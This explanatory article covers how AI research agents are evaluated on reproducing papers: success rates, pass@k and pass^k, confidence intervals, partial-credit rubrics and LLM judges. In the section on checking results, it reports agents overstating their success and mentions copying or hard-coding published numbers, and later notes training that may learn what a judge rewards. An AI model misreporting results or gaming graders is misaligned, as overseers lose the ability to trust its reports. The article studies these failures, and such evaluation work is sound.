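For each task, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the experiment that needs the least compute while still supporting the paper's main claim, and took one target number from it. For a paper about adapting image-and-text models, the target is 79.42% accuracy on one set of test images. The agent receives the target but has to work out the experiment's settings from the paper. It also receives a GPU-time budget based on the experiment's estimated compute, up to 96 hours on an H100 data-center GPU.

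The equal-sized tiers make comparison easier but do not match the mix of papers at the conference. Of the 687 papers that the researchers' classifier could fully check, 33% belonged in Run, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement, and the rest were unsuitable. Weighting the tiers by those shares would raise DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall success rate from 27% to about 30%. That figure still excludes papers whose experiments need more than 96 GPU-hours or a paid model service.

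The evidence that success falls between the first and last tiers is stronger than the evidence that it falls steadily. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the difference between Run and Reimplement is 2.7 times its standard error, which would be unlikely by chance. The difference between Run and Retrain is only 1.2 times its standard error, which chance could easily explain. For each of the other three agents, the success rates in Run and Retrain were within nine percentage points of each other. But all four agents had their lowest rate in Reimplement.

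The agents differed much more in how often they reached at least a partial result than in how often they fully reproduced a paper. Each run received a score from 0 to 10, with 6 or more counting as at least a partial result and 8 or more as a full reproduction. On the 33 Retrain papers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached at least a partial result on 22 and MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest agent, on nine. Full reproductions ranged only from five to nine papers (15% to 27%) across the four agents. The stronger agents got further with most papers but often failed to reach the published number.

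### Checking where the numbers came from

An agent can report the right number without producing it, for instance by copying it from the paper. So an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, traced every reported number to the program run that produced it and checked that the agent had used the right data and settings. The judge could recalculate results from saved files but did not repeat the experiments. Copied or hard-coded numbers scored zero.

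This checking matters because the agents' own verdicts were unreliable. They claimed success in 128 runs, while the judge confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the judge confirmed only ten. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 while the judge confirmed 27.

Three people then graded all 396 runs that had started, one person per run, without seeing the judge's scores. The agreement on which runs were successful had an F1 score of 0.82. This measure is

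F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of runs that both the judge and the person passed, FP the number only the judge passed, and FN the number only the person passed. Suppose the people had also passed 73 runs. An F1 of 0.82 would then mean that both passed about 60 runs, and that each passed about 13 that the other failed. Such errors largely cancel out in the overall rate, but they matter more in a small tier, where one changed verdict moves an agent's rate by three percentage points. And because only one person graded each run, the study cannot show how often two people would have agreed.

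### How much of the drop comes from missing code?

The three tiers contain different papers, so missing code may not be the only reason for the drop from 41% to 15%. Authors who release no code may also describe their methods less fully, or their methods may be harder to rebuild.

Another possible cause is that the agents had seen some of the released code during training. Salunkhe and colleagues point out that this could raise scores in Run and Retrain. The drop to Reimplement would then be larger than the effect of having to write the code.

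The reasons for failure do support the idea that missing code makes the work harder. In 38 of the 132 Reimplement runs, compared with 63 of the 400 runs across all three tiers, the agent wrote the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method usually checked it against a published figure before using much GPU time. In another 76 runs, most of them with released code, the agent followed the right procedure but missed the target. Nobody repeated these experiments by hand, so the cause could be the agent, random variation, different hardware or an error in the paper.

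The levels of success also depend on which agents were tested. The four agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. Later versions of two of the tested models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, came seventh and tenth of 12 on the capability scale in FrontierCS 2. The best agents available in 2026 would probably do better than 41%, 27% and 15%, but it is unclear whether the drop between tiers would shrink.

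The 41% for papers with code is far below the near-perfect scores on *CORE-Bench Hard*, partly because the agents tested on RECLAIM were weaker. Unlike CORE-Bench, RECLAIM also includes papers whose released code may not give the published result. For seven of its papers, the released settings differed from those in the paper. Another problem was that some software packages had no ready-made version for the computers' type of processor.

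A shortage of GPU time was not the main problem. The agents used only 1,888 of the 10,208 GPU-hours available. Unsuccessful runs used 29% of their budget on average, and most of these agents stopped with time left. The 48 runs with a 96-hour budget used 6.2% of it, and only one succeeded. In AutoExperiment, by contrast, the same small budget had to cover more and more work. NatureBench, another research benchmark, allows four hours for every task, and Salunkhe and colleagues cite its finding that a lack of time or budget caused 24.4% of failed runs.

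## What does a success rate say, and what do repeated attempts add?

The success rate is the number of successful runs divided by the total number of runs. An agent that tries 20 tasks once each and passes 7 has a success rate of 35%. The meaning of that figure depends on the pass condition, the rule the grader uses to count a run as a success.

### How the pass condition shapes the rate

For a single function, the pass condition is usually a set of unit tests, like the ten test cases that each function in SciReplicate-Bench must pass. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of handwritten programming problems with such tests. Comparing the model's code with a reference solution would have failed correct programs that were written differently.

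Wrong code can pass a benchmark that has too few tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes a version of HumanEval with 80 times as many tests and some corrected reference solutions. Success rates on a single try fell by up to 19.3%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a faulty program that passed the original tests. It was supposed to pick the positive numbers from a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests didn't catch this because they contained only whole numbers.

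An experiment usually passes if its result falls within a numerical tolerance. In the leaf task, the agent's 0.79 passed because it was within 5% of the paper's 0.80. With a tolerance of 0.5%, only results from 0.796 to 0.804 would pass, and the same run would fail.

The agent's code could still be correct. Training usually starts from random numbers and goes through the photographs in a random order. Both depend on a number called the seed, so changing the seed changes the result slightly. Suppose the original code gave 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 with five seeds. All five results would pass at 5%, but only one would pass at 0.5%, so correct code would have a success rate of 20%. Reusing the original seed may not help, because rewritten code can draw its random numbers in a different order. The tolerance should therefore be at least as wide as the normal spread between seeds, but a wider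 tolerance lets more wrong code pass by luck. Averaging over several seeds allows a tighter tolerance but needs more compute.

When the task is a whole paper, a replication can pass if it supports the main claim. Suppose the leaf paper claims that weighting the classes raises balanced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80. One replication gets 0.64 without weighting and 0.74 with it, so both numbers miss the 5% tolerance, but the improvement is as large as in the paper. Another gets 0.73 and 0.76, which are within the tolerance, but the improvement is only 0.03 and could be due to the random seeds. A grader that checks the numbers would pass only the second replication, while one that checks the claim might pass only the first.

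### Succeeding at least once, or every time

Agents can give different results on the same task, so researchers often run each task several times. Two measures then describe opposite needs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has had n runs at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

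pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first formula subtracts the share of choices that contain only failures, and the second takes the share that contain only successes. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeded in four of eight runs, and k is 3. There are C(8, 3) = 56 ways to choose three runs. Four of these contain only failures and four contain only successes, so

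pass@3 = 1 − 4/56 ≈ 93%

pass^3 = 4/56 ≈ 7%

A simpler method uses the observed rate of 50% directly, giving 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% for pass@3 and 0.5³ = 12.5% for pass^3. On average, this underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k. The formulas above avoid that bias, and using more than k runs also makes the estimates less noisy. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* used 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

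The average success rate is not enough to work out either measure, because it doesn't show how the successes are spread over the tasks. Both agents in this table succeed in half of their runs:

| Measure | Always solves half the tasks, never the rest | Has a 50% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50% | 50% |
| pass@3 | 50% | 87.5% |
| pass^3 | 50% | 12.5% |

Real agents are somewhere in between. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older model that solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The gain from more tries was also limited in AutoExperiment, where five attempts raised GPT-4o's success rate from 35.3% to 48.2%.

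pass^k comes from customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had agents handle requests such as returning an order, with a language model playing the customer. The customer's wording changed from run to run, but the correct final state of the shop's database stayed the same. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

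pass@k suits an agent whose output someone checks. If a person can recognize the correct result among five attempts, four failures cost only time and money. The measure assumes that the check is reliable, though, and a research result can take a long time to check.

pass^k suits an agent left alone with a task that comes up repeatedly, such as rerunning an analysis whenever new data arrive. One bad run can then do damage before anyone notices. If an unattended agent does a job only once, the relevant figure is its chance of success in a single run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

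### How large the gap is in practice

An agent can solve far more tasks once than it can solve consistently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results from 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.6% in all 20 runs (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single runs, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%. Choosing an agent by its single-run score could therefore mean choosing a less consistent one.

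These pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because they use the simpler method. A task that an agent solves in 19 of 20 runs adds 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 to the total, when it should add 0 because the agent failed once. GPT-5.2's pass^20 is 11.8% by this method, but it solved only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) in all 20 runs.

Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency had improved little over two years. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, with five runs per task. They measured how consistent the outcomes were with

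consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs on a task that succeed. A task that an agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. Four successes in five runs give only (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Consistency remained low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An early preprint of the study miscalculated this measure, so its figures should not be used.

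Models newer than GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in that study, may have improved more. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra's single-run rate was 12 points higher than GPT-5.2's (58.3% against 46.3%), but its pass^20 was 35 points higher. One pair of models on one benchmark does not show that the problem is disappearing.

Models are also inconsistent on very simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one question and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, they averaged 85.8%.

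Small differences between models on a single try became large when all 16 answers in a family had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on whole families. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

Because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier test panel had failed, these figures do not estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general. The models also answered directly, without tools, so the results do not show how a research agent would behave over hundreds of steps.

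Evidence from research tasks is thinner, since each run can take hours or days. Siegel and colleagues found in 2024 that their GPT-4o agent had a success rate of 22.2% on CORE-Bench's hardest level but a pass^3 of 8.9%. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis in several stages, GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly at least once in three attempts on 54% of one group of 48 tasks, and in all three attempts on 31%. Both figures were zero on another group of 18 tasks, so a small gap between them can mean that an agent is consistently wrong.

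### Retrying until a checker accepts

An agent can use retries without a person if something else decides when to stop, such as a set of tests or an LLM judge. Suppose a run is right with chance p, and the checker accepts right answers with chance a and wrong ones with chance b. Then an accepted answer is right with chance

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a run is right with probability p = 0.35, a right answer is accepted with probability a = 0.9, and a wrong answer is accepted with probability b = 0.3. The chance that a run is right and accepted is 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315, and the chance that it is wrong and accepted is 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability 0.315 / (0.315 + 0.195) ≈ 62%.

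Retrying cannot raise the success rate above this 62%, because each new answer that the checker accepts has the same chance of being wrong. Iyengar's formula for the chance of submitting a right answer within N attempts is

62% × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s = 0.51 is the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt. This table assumes that the agent submits the first accepted answer:

| Attempts allowed | Submits a right answer | Submits a wrong answer | Right answer with a perfect checker |
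|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5% | 19.5% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 54.5% | 33.7% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 37.2% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 61.7% | 38.2% | 98.7% |

A stricter checker would help more than further attempts. If it accepted 10% of wrong answers instead of 30%, the ceiling would rise from 62% to 83%. Accepting every right answer instead of 90% would raise it only to 64%.

The ceiling is lower on hard tasks. With the same checker and p = 0.05, an accepted answer is right only 14% of the time. This explains why Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts. The agent solves the easy tasks early, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where the first accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

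Whether retries are worthwhile also depends on how much harm a mistake does. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and tried different penalties for wrong programs that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though attempts were free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try. In the worked example, submitting accepted answers does more harm than good once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a right one (0.315 / 0.195).

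LLM judges can be much worse than the checker in this example. In Iyengar's analysis of eight judges on answers to mathematics problems, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of the right answers but also 51% of the wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine such verdicts raised these rates to 96% and 53%, which hardly changed the success rate. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. On a set of science questions, however, using nine verdicts instead of one raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 points. It is therefore worth measuring a and b on a sample of tasks with known answers before paying for more judges.

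The checker's error rate also depends on the agent. Iyengar reports that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to catch, but its accepted programs can still be right more often because more of its programs are right to begin with.

### How uncertain a success rate is

A benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks that an agent might face, so its success rate is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which for one run on each of n tasks is

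SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

where p̂ is the observed success rate. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If an agent replicates 10 of 20 papers, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 11 points, and the interval is 50% plus or minus 22 points. Halving that width would take four times as many papers.

This formula works poorly for small benchmarks. If an agent passed all 20 papers, the standard error would be zero, as if it were certain to pass every other paper too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate, or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is 30% to 70% for 10 successes out of 20, and 84%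 to 100% for 20 out of 20. For Claude Opus 5.5's 28 successes out of 48 on FrontierCS 2, it is 44% to 71%.

Repeating runs on the same papers reduces the uncertainty in a success rate less than adding papers does. If an agent tries each of the 20 papers ten times, the 200 runs are not independent. When one paper has unusually clear instructions, all ten of its runs benefit, and they are weak evidence of how the agent would do on other papers. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval of only 7 points either way, which is too narrow.

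Miller separates the two sources of uncertainty. With K runs on each of n tasks, the squared standard error is

SE² = (V_tasks + V_runs / K) / n

where V_tasks measures how much success rates differ between tasks, and V_runs how much results vary between runs on the same task. More runs reduce only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the tasks, which gives V_tasks = 1/12 and V_runs = 1/6. The 95% intervals are then:

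| Papers | Runs per paper | Total runs | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | ±22 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | ±15 points |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±13 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±10 points |

With 100 runs, testing 100 papers once each gives a better estimate of the average success rate than testing 20 papers five times each. Estimating pass^k still requires several runs per paper.

Resampling by task gives an interval that takes this into account. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, uses this method because results from the same task were correlated (0.48 on a scale where 1 means that all runs on a task agree). For the 20 papers, it works like this:

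1. Calculate the agent's success rate on each paper from its ten runs.
2. Draw 20 papers at random from the 20, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the success rates of the papers drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

With only 20 papers, the result is still rough. Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling also gives intervals that are too narrow on small benchmarks. No interval corrects for bias in how the papers were chosen, such as leaving out papers whose code is hard to run.

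Two agents that try the same papers should be compared paper by paper. Miller recommends calculating the difference in their success rates on each paper and then the standard error of those differences. This usually gives a narrower interval, because both agents tend to struggle with the same papers.

Scores also change when the same agent repeats the same benchmark. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. An improvement of two or three points in a single evaluation could therefore be chance.

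The variation remained even at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model always choose the most likely next token. Computers can round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, which occasionally changes which token is chosen. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. One different token can lead an agent to open a different file, which may change everything it does afterwards.

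## How is a long task scored when only parts of it work?

Most benchmarks that ask for a whole paper give partial credit, so a run that gets one experiment wrong scores higher than one that produces nothing. The score depends on how the benchmark's builders divide and weight the work, and on how well the grader judges each part.

### A tree of requirements

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agent received each paper with some clarifications from its authors but could not use the authors' code. It had to write its own repository, with one script that runs all the experiments. The researchers ran that script on a fresh machine before grading.

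They also wrote a rubric for each paper together with one of its authors, which took several weeks per paper. The rubric is a tree. At the top is the whole replication, and below it are the paper's main contributions. These divide into smaller and smaller parts, down to single requirements that an expert could check in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees contain 8,316 such requirements, which are of three types:

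- Code: the source code appears to implement some part of the method correctly.
- Execution: the script actually ran that part.
- Result: the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

The grader gives each requirement a 0 or a 1. Every part of the tree also has a weight, which expresses its importance compared with the other parts on the same branch. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the parts below it:

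S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where s is the score of each part and w its weight. Repeating this calculation up to the top of the tree gives the score for the paper.

Suppose an agent has to replicate the paper on diseased leaves from its text alone. A small rubric could have three branches, with weights of 1, 2 and 2:

| Branch | Requirement | Type | Weight in branch | Share of total | Score |
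|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data (1) | Split the photographs as in the paper | Code | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| Weighted training (2) | Compute the class weights | Code | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| | Train with them and record the accuracy | Execution | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| | Balanced accuracy is about 0.80 | Result | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| Comparison (2) | Write a version without class weights | Code | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| | Train it and record the accuracy | Execution | 1 | 10% | 0 |
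| | Weighting adds about 0.10 to the accuracy | Result | 2 | 20% | 0 |

The scores move up the tree like this:

1. The data branch scores 1.
2. Weighted training scores (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.5.
3. The comparison scores (1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.25.
4. The whole replication scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25) / 5 = 0.5.

The agent gets 50%, although it obtained neither of the paper's results.

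In the main tests of early 2025, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2% in the same harness and 24.4% in one that stopped it from finishing early. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

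Newer models have replaced all of these, so the 2025 scores are weak evidence about current agents. The best agent in *PaperBenchX* scored 59%, but comparing that with the 2025 scores doesn't measure progress, because the benchmark has different papers, fields and rubrics.

### Averaging the parts or requiring all of them

An agent can have a high average score without finishing any task. Suppose a benchmark has ten papers, each with ten equally weighted requirements. One agent writes and runs all the code for every paper, which meets seven of the ten requirements, but never obtains the three results that the paper reports. It scores 70% and replicates no paper. Another agent also scores 70%, but it does so by replicating seven papers completely and crashing at the start of the other three.

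*EXP-Bench* (2025) divides an experiment into design, implementation, execution and conclusion. Agents made errors in all four, including implementations that lacked essential components (39.7%), conclusions that lacked content (26.2%), faulty scripts or files (23.8%), and designs that left out or misclassified variables (16.1%). An experiment is complete only if all four parts are right, and different runs fail at different parts, so far fewer experiments are complete than are right in any one part.

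The same gap appears in PaperBenchX. The ten agents that Wu and colleagues tested averaged 49% in partial credit, but only 80 of their 930 submissions (8.6%) passed the 90% threshold for full reproduction. Those 80 submissions covered 22 papers, and no agent fully reproduced any of the other 71.

A threshold of 90% is more forgiving than requiring every part, which helps because a grader can reject correct work. If the grader recognized correct work 98% of the time, independently for each requirement, a perfect submission for a paper with the median 38 requirements would pass them all only 0.98³⁸ ≈ 46% of the time. But an agent can also pass while failing any one requirement that carries less than 10% of the weight, even if it is the paper's main result. A rubric can prevent this by giving the main result more weight or making it compulsory.

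### Rubrics beyond machine learning

Several benchmarks from 2026 extend partial scoring to other fields. They differ in how much information they give the agent and in who writes the requirements.

*ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives an agent a research question, related literature and raw data, and has it write a report. Experts have turned the main findings of a paper hidden from the agent into weighted requirements for the report. A score of 50 means that the report's evidence is as strong as the paper's, and a higher score means that it is stronger.

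*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a biology study's raw data and instructions on which methods to use. The agent has to produce data files, such as a table showing which genes are more active in one group of cells than in another. A program then compares these files with the published ones.

*ReplicatorBench*, which is based on human replications of social science studies, grades the process as well as the outcome. Its checkpoints cover extracting the original claim, searching for new data, and planning, running and interpreting the analysis. At the end, the agent judges whether the claim replicated, and the benchmark compares its verdict with the human team's.

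*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) introduces Replica, in which an agent has one hour to recreate a figure removed from a paper. If the full experiment would take too long, the agent is supposed to run a smaller version that tests the same claim. Claude Opus 4.7 writes the rubric for each task.

| Benchmark | Size | Grader | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchClawBench | 40 tasks in 10 fields | GPT-5.1 | 21.5 points (50 matches the paper) |
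| BixBench3 | 20 studies, 138 data files | Program | 48% of files per study |
| PaperBenchX | 93 papers, 3,168 requirements | GPT-5.6 Sol and programmed checks | 59% partial credit, 13 papers in full |
| ReplicatorBench | 39 studies, 3,128 checkpoints | GPT-4o, with a direct comparison of verdicts | Correct verdict on 77% of studies |
| Replica | 310 figures from 100 papers | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Better than two leading agents on 60% of test tasks |

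The scores in the last column are on different scales. ResearchClawBench's 21.5, for example, is out of 100, but an agent that matched every paper would score only 50.

### What partial scores are good for

Partial scores can show where agents fail, which a single success rate does not. In PaperBenchX, the success rate was 8.6%, but the average score was 63% for setting up the scientific model, 62% for running it, and 43% for validation, which covers processing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim. Scores also varied by field, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science.

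In ReplicatorBench, the weak point was the search for data. The agent built on GPT-5 scored 95% for execution and 91% for interpretation, but it found all the necessary data for only three of the 19 studies where the data were available online. The benchmark supplies the correct data for the later stages, so a failed search does not lower the later scores. This makes it easier to locate the problem, but the 95% is little evidence of how well the agent would do working alone from start to finish.

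Failures do not always accumulate along a chain of analyses. Koch and colleagues sorted their 138 files by how many steps each was from the raw data. Averaged over 13 models, the pass rate was 30% for files one step away, 44% for files two steps away, and 24% for files three or more steps away. Files at two steps passed more often than the one-step files they depend on, possibly because a small deviation can make an early file fail without changing the later analysis much.

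Partial credit also distinguishes between agents that rarely finish. In PaperBenchX, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 each fully reproduced seven papers. Their partial scores were 53%, 49%, 45% and 41%, respectively, so they differed in how far they got on the papers they didn't fully reproduce.

A third use of partial credit is in training. One common method has a model try the same task several times and then reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails and scores 0, there is nothing to reinforce. With partial credit, the model can still learn from the attempt that got furthest.

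Falck and colleagues used Replica's scores in this way to train Faraday, a small model that directs GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. They trained Faraday on machine-learning papers and tested it on papers that apply AI to other sciences, where it scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks.

Some of this gain could come from learning what the judge rewards, because the same kind of judge gave both the training and test scores. Falck and colleagues therefore showed human experts 41 cases in which the judge strongly preferred Faraday's run. The experts ranked Faraday's run above both rivals in 29 of them. This supports the judge in clear cases, but it cannot show that people would prefer Faraday on average.

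### How partial scores mislead

A partial score can come mostly from the easier parts of a task. PaperBench's results by type of requirement show this clearly:

| Who attempted the papers | Code | Execution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, in the harness that prevented early finishes | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts (three papers only) | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

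Claude scored 21.0% overall, almost entirely for code that Starace and colleagues' judge rated plausible after reading it. Very little of that code produced a result, and some of it never ran. The researchers included code requirements so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved, but an agent can therefore score 20% without replicating any finding.

Only 566 of the 8,316 requirements (7%) concern results. How much each type counts also depends on the weights, and Claude's total of 21.0% is hard to reach from the rates in the table unless code carried somewhat more than half of the weight on average. PaperBench also has a cheaper version that grades only the code, on which o1 scored 43.4%. o1's scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated across papers (r = 0.48), so the cheaper version is a poor substitute for the full one.

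The weights are judgments on which reasonable people could differ. In the diseased-leaves example, each result has a weight of 2. Lowering that weight to 1 would raise the agent's score from 50% to 60%, and raising it to 6 would lower the score to 35%, for the same work. PaperBench's weights reflect importance, not difficulty, so a high score does not mean the agent did the hard parts.

An agent may also do well on the parts of a task and still reach a wrong conclusion. In ReplicatorBench, GPT-5-mini scored 87% for interpreting its results, but only 49% of its verdicts on whether the claim replicated were correct. Since 20 of the 39 claims met the criteria for replication, an agent that always answered "yes" would have done slightly better.

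Stage scores can depend on how an agent organizes its work. GPT-5 scored lower than o3 in ReplicatorBench's design stage (79% against 84%), partly because it left inspecting the data and translating the code until the execution stage. ReplicatorBench describes this as a different way of dividing the task rather than a real weakness.

A more serious example in PaperBenchX involves a paper on a device that passes light between an optical fiber and a chip. Kimi K3 scored highest of any agent for setting up the model (84%), but one of its main simulations returned no valid numbers. GPT-6 Astra received full credit for running the simulations but only 42% for validation, because one calculated coupling was far too low.

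A report can also look good without containing the important evidence. Claude Code had the best average score in ResearchClawBench, 21.5 points, while its reports scored 76 out of 100 on a separate rating of professionalism. In a task on quantum computing, the best agent correctly showed that a quantum circuit's accuracy falls as the circuit gets deeper. It earned 47 and 40 points on two requirements, where a full match earns 50. But it left out most of the checks that the paper used to support its estimate, and its total was only 27.

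### Grading files by program

Koch and colleagues avoid some of these problems by grading data files with a program. For a table of gene activity, the program scores whether the agent has the right rows, columns and values, each up to 1. It multiplies these scores, so a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. Scores of 0.95, 1.00 and 0.90 give 0.86, while 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90 give 0.77.

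A file passes if it scores at least 0.80. To choose this threshold, the researchers asked experts to rate 25 files from 1 to 5 for how well each preserved the biological meaning of the original. The files rated 4 or 5 had an average score of 0.80. Some of them probably scored below that average, so the threshold would fail them even though the experts found them acceptable.

A scoring program can also be too literal. Claude Opus 5 did well on most of the studies, but its overall score fell to 41% because it put some files in the wrong format in three of them.

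The larger limitation is that the agent has to follow the original method, because a different valid method could produce a different file. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analyzing microscope images, leaves the choice of tools to the agent. This works because different methods should find the same cells in an image, and a program can compare the cells the agent found with a known correct outline. Many research questions have no answer that is independent of the method, so a person or a language model has to grade the work.

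### How LLM judges err

Grading one PaperBench submission by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used an LLM judge. The judge grades one requirement at a time, using the paper, the requirement and the most relevant files. They tested it by grading replications of five papers by hand and comparing the verdicts. With o3-mini as the judge, the F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts, and the accuracy was 83%. With about 416 requirements per paper, that accuracy would mean about 70 wrong verdicts per submission.

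Grading quality depends heavily on the judging model. GPT-4o-mini reached an F1 of 0.59 and GPT-4o reached 0.73. The larger o1 reached 0.84, hardly better than o3-mini, but cost $830 per paper compared with $66 for o3-mini. Replacing the judge can change the scores even if the agents stay the same, so a benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing which model graded it.

The o3-mini judge's reliability also depended on the type of requirement. Its F1 was 0.94 for results, 0.82 for execution and 0.72 for code, where the agents earned most of their points.

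Wrong verdicts do not necessarily cancel out. If an agent truly meets a share s of the requirements, and a and b are again the chances that correct and incorrect work is accepted, the expected score is

as + b(1 − s)

Suppose a judge accepts 85% of the requirements an agent meets (a = 0.85) and 15% of those it doesn't (b = 0.15). An agent that truly meets 10% of the requirements would score 22%, because the judge has many more unmet requirements to wrongly accept than met ones to wrongly reject. An agent that meets 60% would score 57%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the two agents from 50 points to 35.

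Detailed requirements help to keep a judge strict. Starace and colleagues tried merging the 361 requirements for one paper into fewer, broader ones, and had o3-mini grade the same submission each time:

| Number of requirements | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 9 | 48% |
| 30 | 30% |
| 90 | 27% |
| 361 | 25% |

When o3-mini graded the whole submission at once, it missed most of what was wrong. Grading against 30 requirements was nearly as strict as grading against 361, and ten times cheaper. This was only one submission, though, and the researchers also saw cases where the shortened rubrics worked badly.

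### Can a model write the rubric too?

Expert rubrics are slow to write. Wu and colleagues needed more than 1,000 hours of doctoral-level work for their 93 tasks. *AutoSOTA* (2026), a system that tries to improve on published AI methods, generates its rubrics automatically because expert rubrics would not scale to large numbers of papers. In 2025, Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 could summarize papers well but could not write a reliable rubric from start to finish.

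In Replica, the model that writes the rubric does not see the original figure, so that the rubric concentrates on the paper's claims rather than details such as the range of an axis. The judge sees the figure, has ten minutes to examine the agent's files, and can rerun the code. It scores the work from 0 to 1 on each of five points: how closely the agent's figure matches the original, whether it supports the claim, whether the experiment is the right one, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether the agent acted honestly. The total is the average of the five scores.

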